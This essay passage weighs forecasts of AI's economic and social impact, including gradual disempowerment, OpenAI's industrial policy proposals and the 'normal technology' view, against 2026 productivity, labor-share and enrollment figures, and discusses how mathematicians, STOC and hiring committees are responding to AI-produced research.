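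None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone, so solving alignment wouldn't prevent it. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but decide very little. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

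*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause between steps would give voters time to respond. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy with strong unions when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained a democracy. That is some reason to think that institutions can survive if people build them before the money arrives. But Norway still needs its nurses and engineers, so its experience doesn't show whether institutions would survive in a state that no longer needed its people's work.

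### OpenAI's industrial policy

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents "people-first" ideas for the approach of superintelligence. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that the 13-page paper covers topics from taxes to the length of the workday. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (2026), the paper proposes a public wealth fund, a 32-hour week, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and a "right to AI". Data centers would pay their own energy costs and bring in local tax revenue.

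Of these proposals, the fund addresses lost wages most directly, but it would have to be huge. If it owned a tenth of every American company, those companies together made $4 trillion a year in profit, and the fund paid out its entire share, each of 340 million people would get less than $1,200 a year.

A larger fund could replace people's income but not their bargaining power, because people who live on a dividend can't strike the way workers can. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil money since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have repeatedly paid less than the original formula called for. A larger fund would therefore help much more with the worse outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* than with the milder one. Giving each citizen shares that the government can't take back might help with both.

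Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, objects that a company preparing to sell shares is once again presenting itself as humanity's responsible guide. Goldman quotes other critics who call the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A shorter week could still be a good idea, whoever suggests it, but it would cost other employers far more than it would cost OpenAI. AI companies themselves would pay for the rule on energy costs, so OpenAI's support for that rule is better evidence of good faith.

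### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the International AI Safety Report, expect a much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates inventing a method from making useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people first try the products and later reorganize their work around them. Each stage has its own delays, and a model's test scores don't show whether a product built on it is useful. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades.

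If AI spreads at that speed, schools, courts and employers will have time to adjust by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb many kinds of shocks, over policies built around one predicted catastrophe. For example, a hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer if a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway AI shuts them down.

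*AI is not normal technology*, a reply, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. Something that grows 25-fold a year from a tiny base also looks unimpressive for a while. Another weakness of the comparison with electricity is that a motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, while a capable AI agent could do at least some of the reorganizing. The agent still couldn't make a hospital's managers, insurers and regulators agree to the new arrangement.

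### What the 2026 figures show

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). This growth rate is at the low end of the past two years' range. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a century of technological progress in a decade means improvement of about 12.5 percent a year, so nothing like that pace has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a figure like this, but so would MacAskill and Moorhouse, because their decade starts only when AI matches the world's researchers.

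Software is a better test, since AI is especially good at writing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). This is good evidence of a gap between what a model can do and what customers get, but not of how long the gap will last.

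Recent data on labor's share of income seem to support Kulveit and colleagues. In the same quarter, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, and 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The 60 percent figure in *Gradual Disempowerment* also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the two figures don't show a ten-point fall. Pay can also rise while labor's share falls. If the share went from 51 to 49.6 percent in a year when total income grew by 5 percent, total pay would rise by about 2 percent. And a chipmaker's enormous profits lower labor's share even if no worker loses a job to AI. The low share is a reason to watch the figure closely, but it doesn't yet show that machines are replacing people.

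Undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, while total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly. Graduate programs in the field lost 27 percent of their students over two years (Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, 2026). This looks like the early retreat from learning that Kulveit and colleagues predict. But enrollment reflects students' expectations about which jobs will survive, and those may be wrong. Visa policy probably explains part of the graduate decline. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) attributes the enrollment decline to the weak job market for graduates, but it also reports that quite a few departments are hiring for several posts at once, perhaps because they are starting AI programs, which may have enrolled some of the missing students.

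So far, all these numbers are consistent with both a slow change and the early part of a fast one. Productivity growth should eventually distinguish the two. If productivity is still growing at 2 percent a year several years after AI can do most research and office work, MacAskill and Moorhouse were wrong about the speed. Sustained growth of 8 or 10 percent a year would be very hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a normal technology.

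### Mathematicians under pressure

Mathematics needs no laboratories, so a fast change should show up there early. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, asked graduate students and postdocs how they were responding to AI in mathematics. They got 268 answers from nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9 percent said it had risen. Seventy-seven percent felt less motivated to do research. Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents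 said they would be "very unhappy" and six said "very happy".

Fifty-five percent also disliked using AI for research, while 31 percent liked it. Yet DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent paid for AI subscriptions themselves and about 17 percent spent $200 a month, mostly for fear of falling behind. This is a small-scale example of the competitive pressure that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, with people adopting a tool they dislike because their rivals have it.

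The survey behind the 70 percent figure probably overrepresents worried people, because it began as a questionnaire within one department, for a letter about the trouble AI was causing, and spread from there. The question was also about a change in the odds of staying, so someone who went from 95 to 90 percent sure counts the same as someone who has nearly given up. But the mood may well be worse now, because almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

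Conferences had a more immediate problem, because AI lets people write papers on important questions without understanding them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference limits each author to five submissions, publishes every paper with its authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

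The organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules, after about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC lists 1,665. The limit may have held back some prolific authors, but it would not stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one paper each. The videos test understanding more directly, but at 25 minutes each they would take nearly 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one person watched each video.

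The organizers also contradict themselves about what the videos are for. Their explanation of the rules says that reviewers will evaluate the paper, not the video. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk". This strengthens the objection in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that judging the videos would hurt non-native English speakers.

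STOC's committee acted quickly, and it describes its rules as experiments that later conferences can keep or drop. A committee of 99 specialists who all see the same problem can work this way far more easily than a legislature. But the rules mainly protect reviewers and audiences, and they don't address whether the students in the survey will have careers.

Some proposals would change how departments hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by theory faculty that asks departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any number of earlier ones. It also asks them to test much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands these works, for example through a "chalk talk" at the blackboard. Etingof and Gerovitch likewise want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination.

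Letting candidates submit fewer papers and asking them harder questions would remove much of the reason to produce AI-written results. But the July 2026 cutoff favors established mathematicians. A candidate with a dozen papers from before then can submit them all, while someone who started a doctorate that fall can never submit more than three. Oral tests take a lot of professors' time. They reward understanding, but that helps young mathematicians only if universities keep paying people to understand what machines have proved. The Simons Foundation (2026) has put $15 million into helping mathematicians adapt, but it can't fund the whole profession.

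Departments also have to make hiring decisions before they know what the job will involve. Fortnow writes that a company could wait until it has a better idea of AI's role in research and teaching, but a department that leaves a post empty this year may not have it next year.
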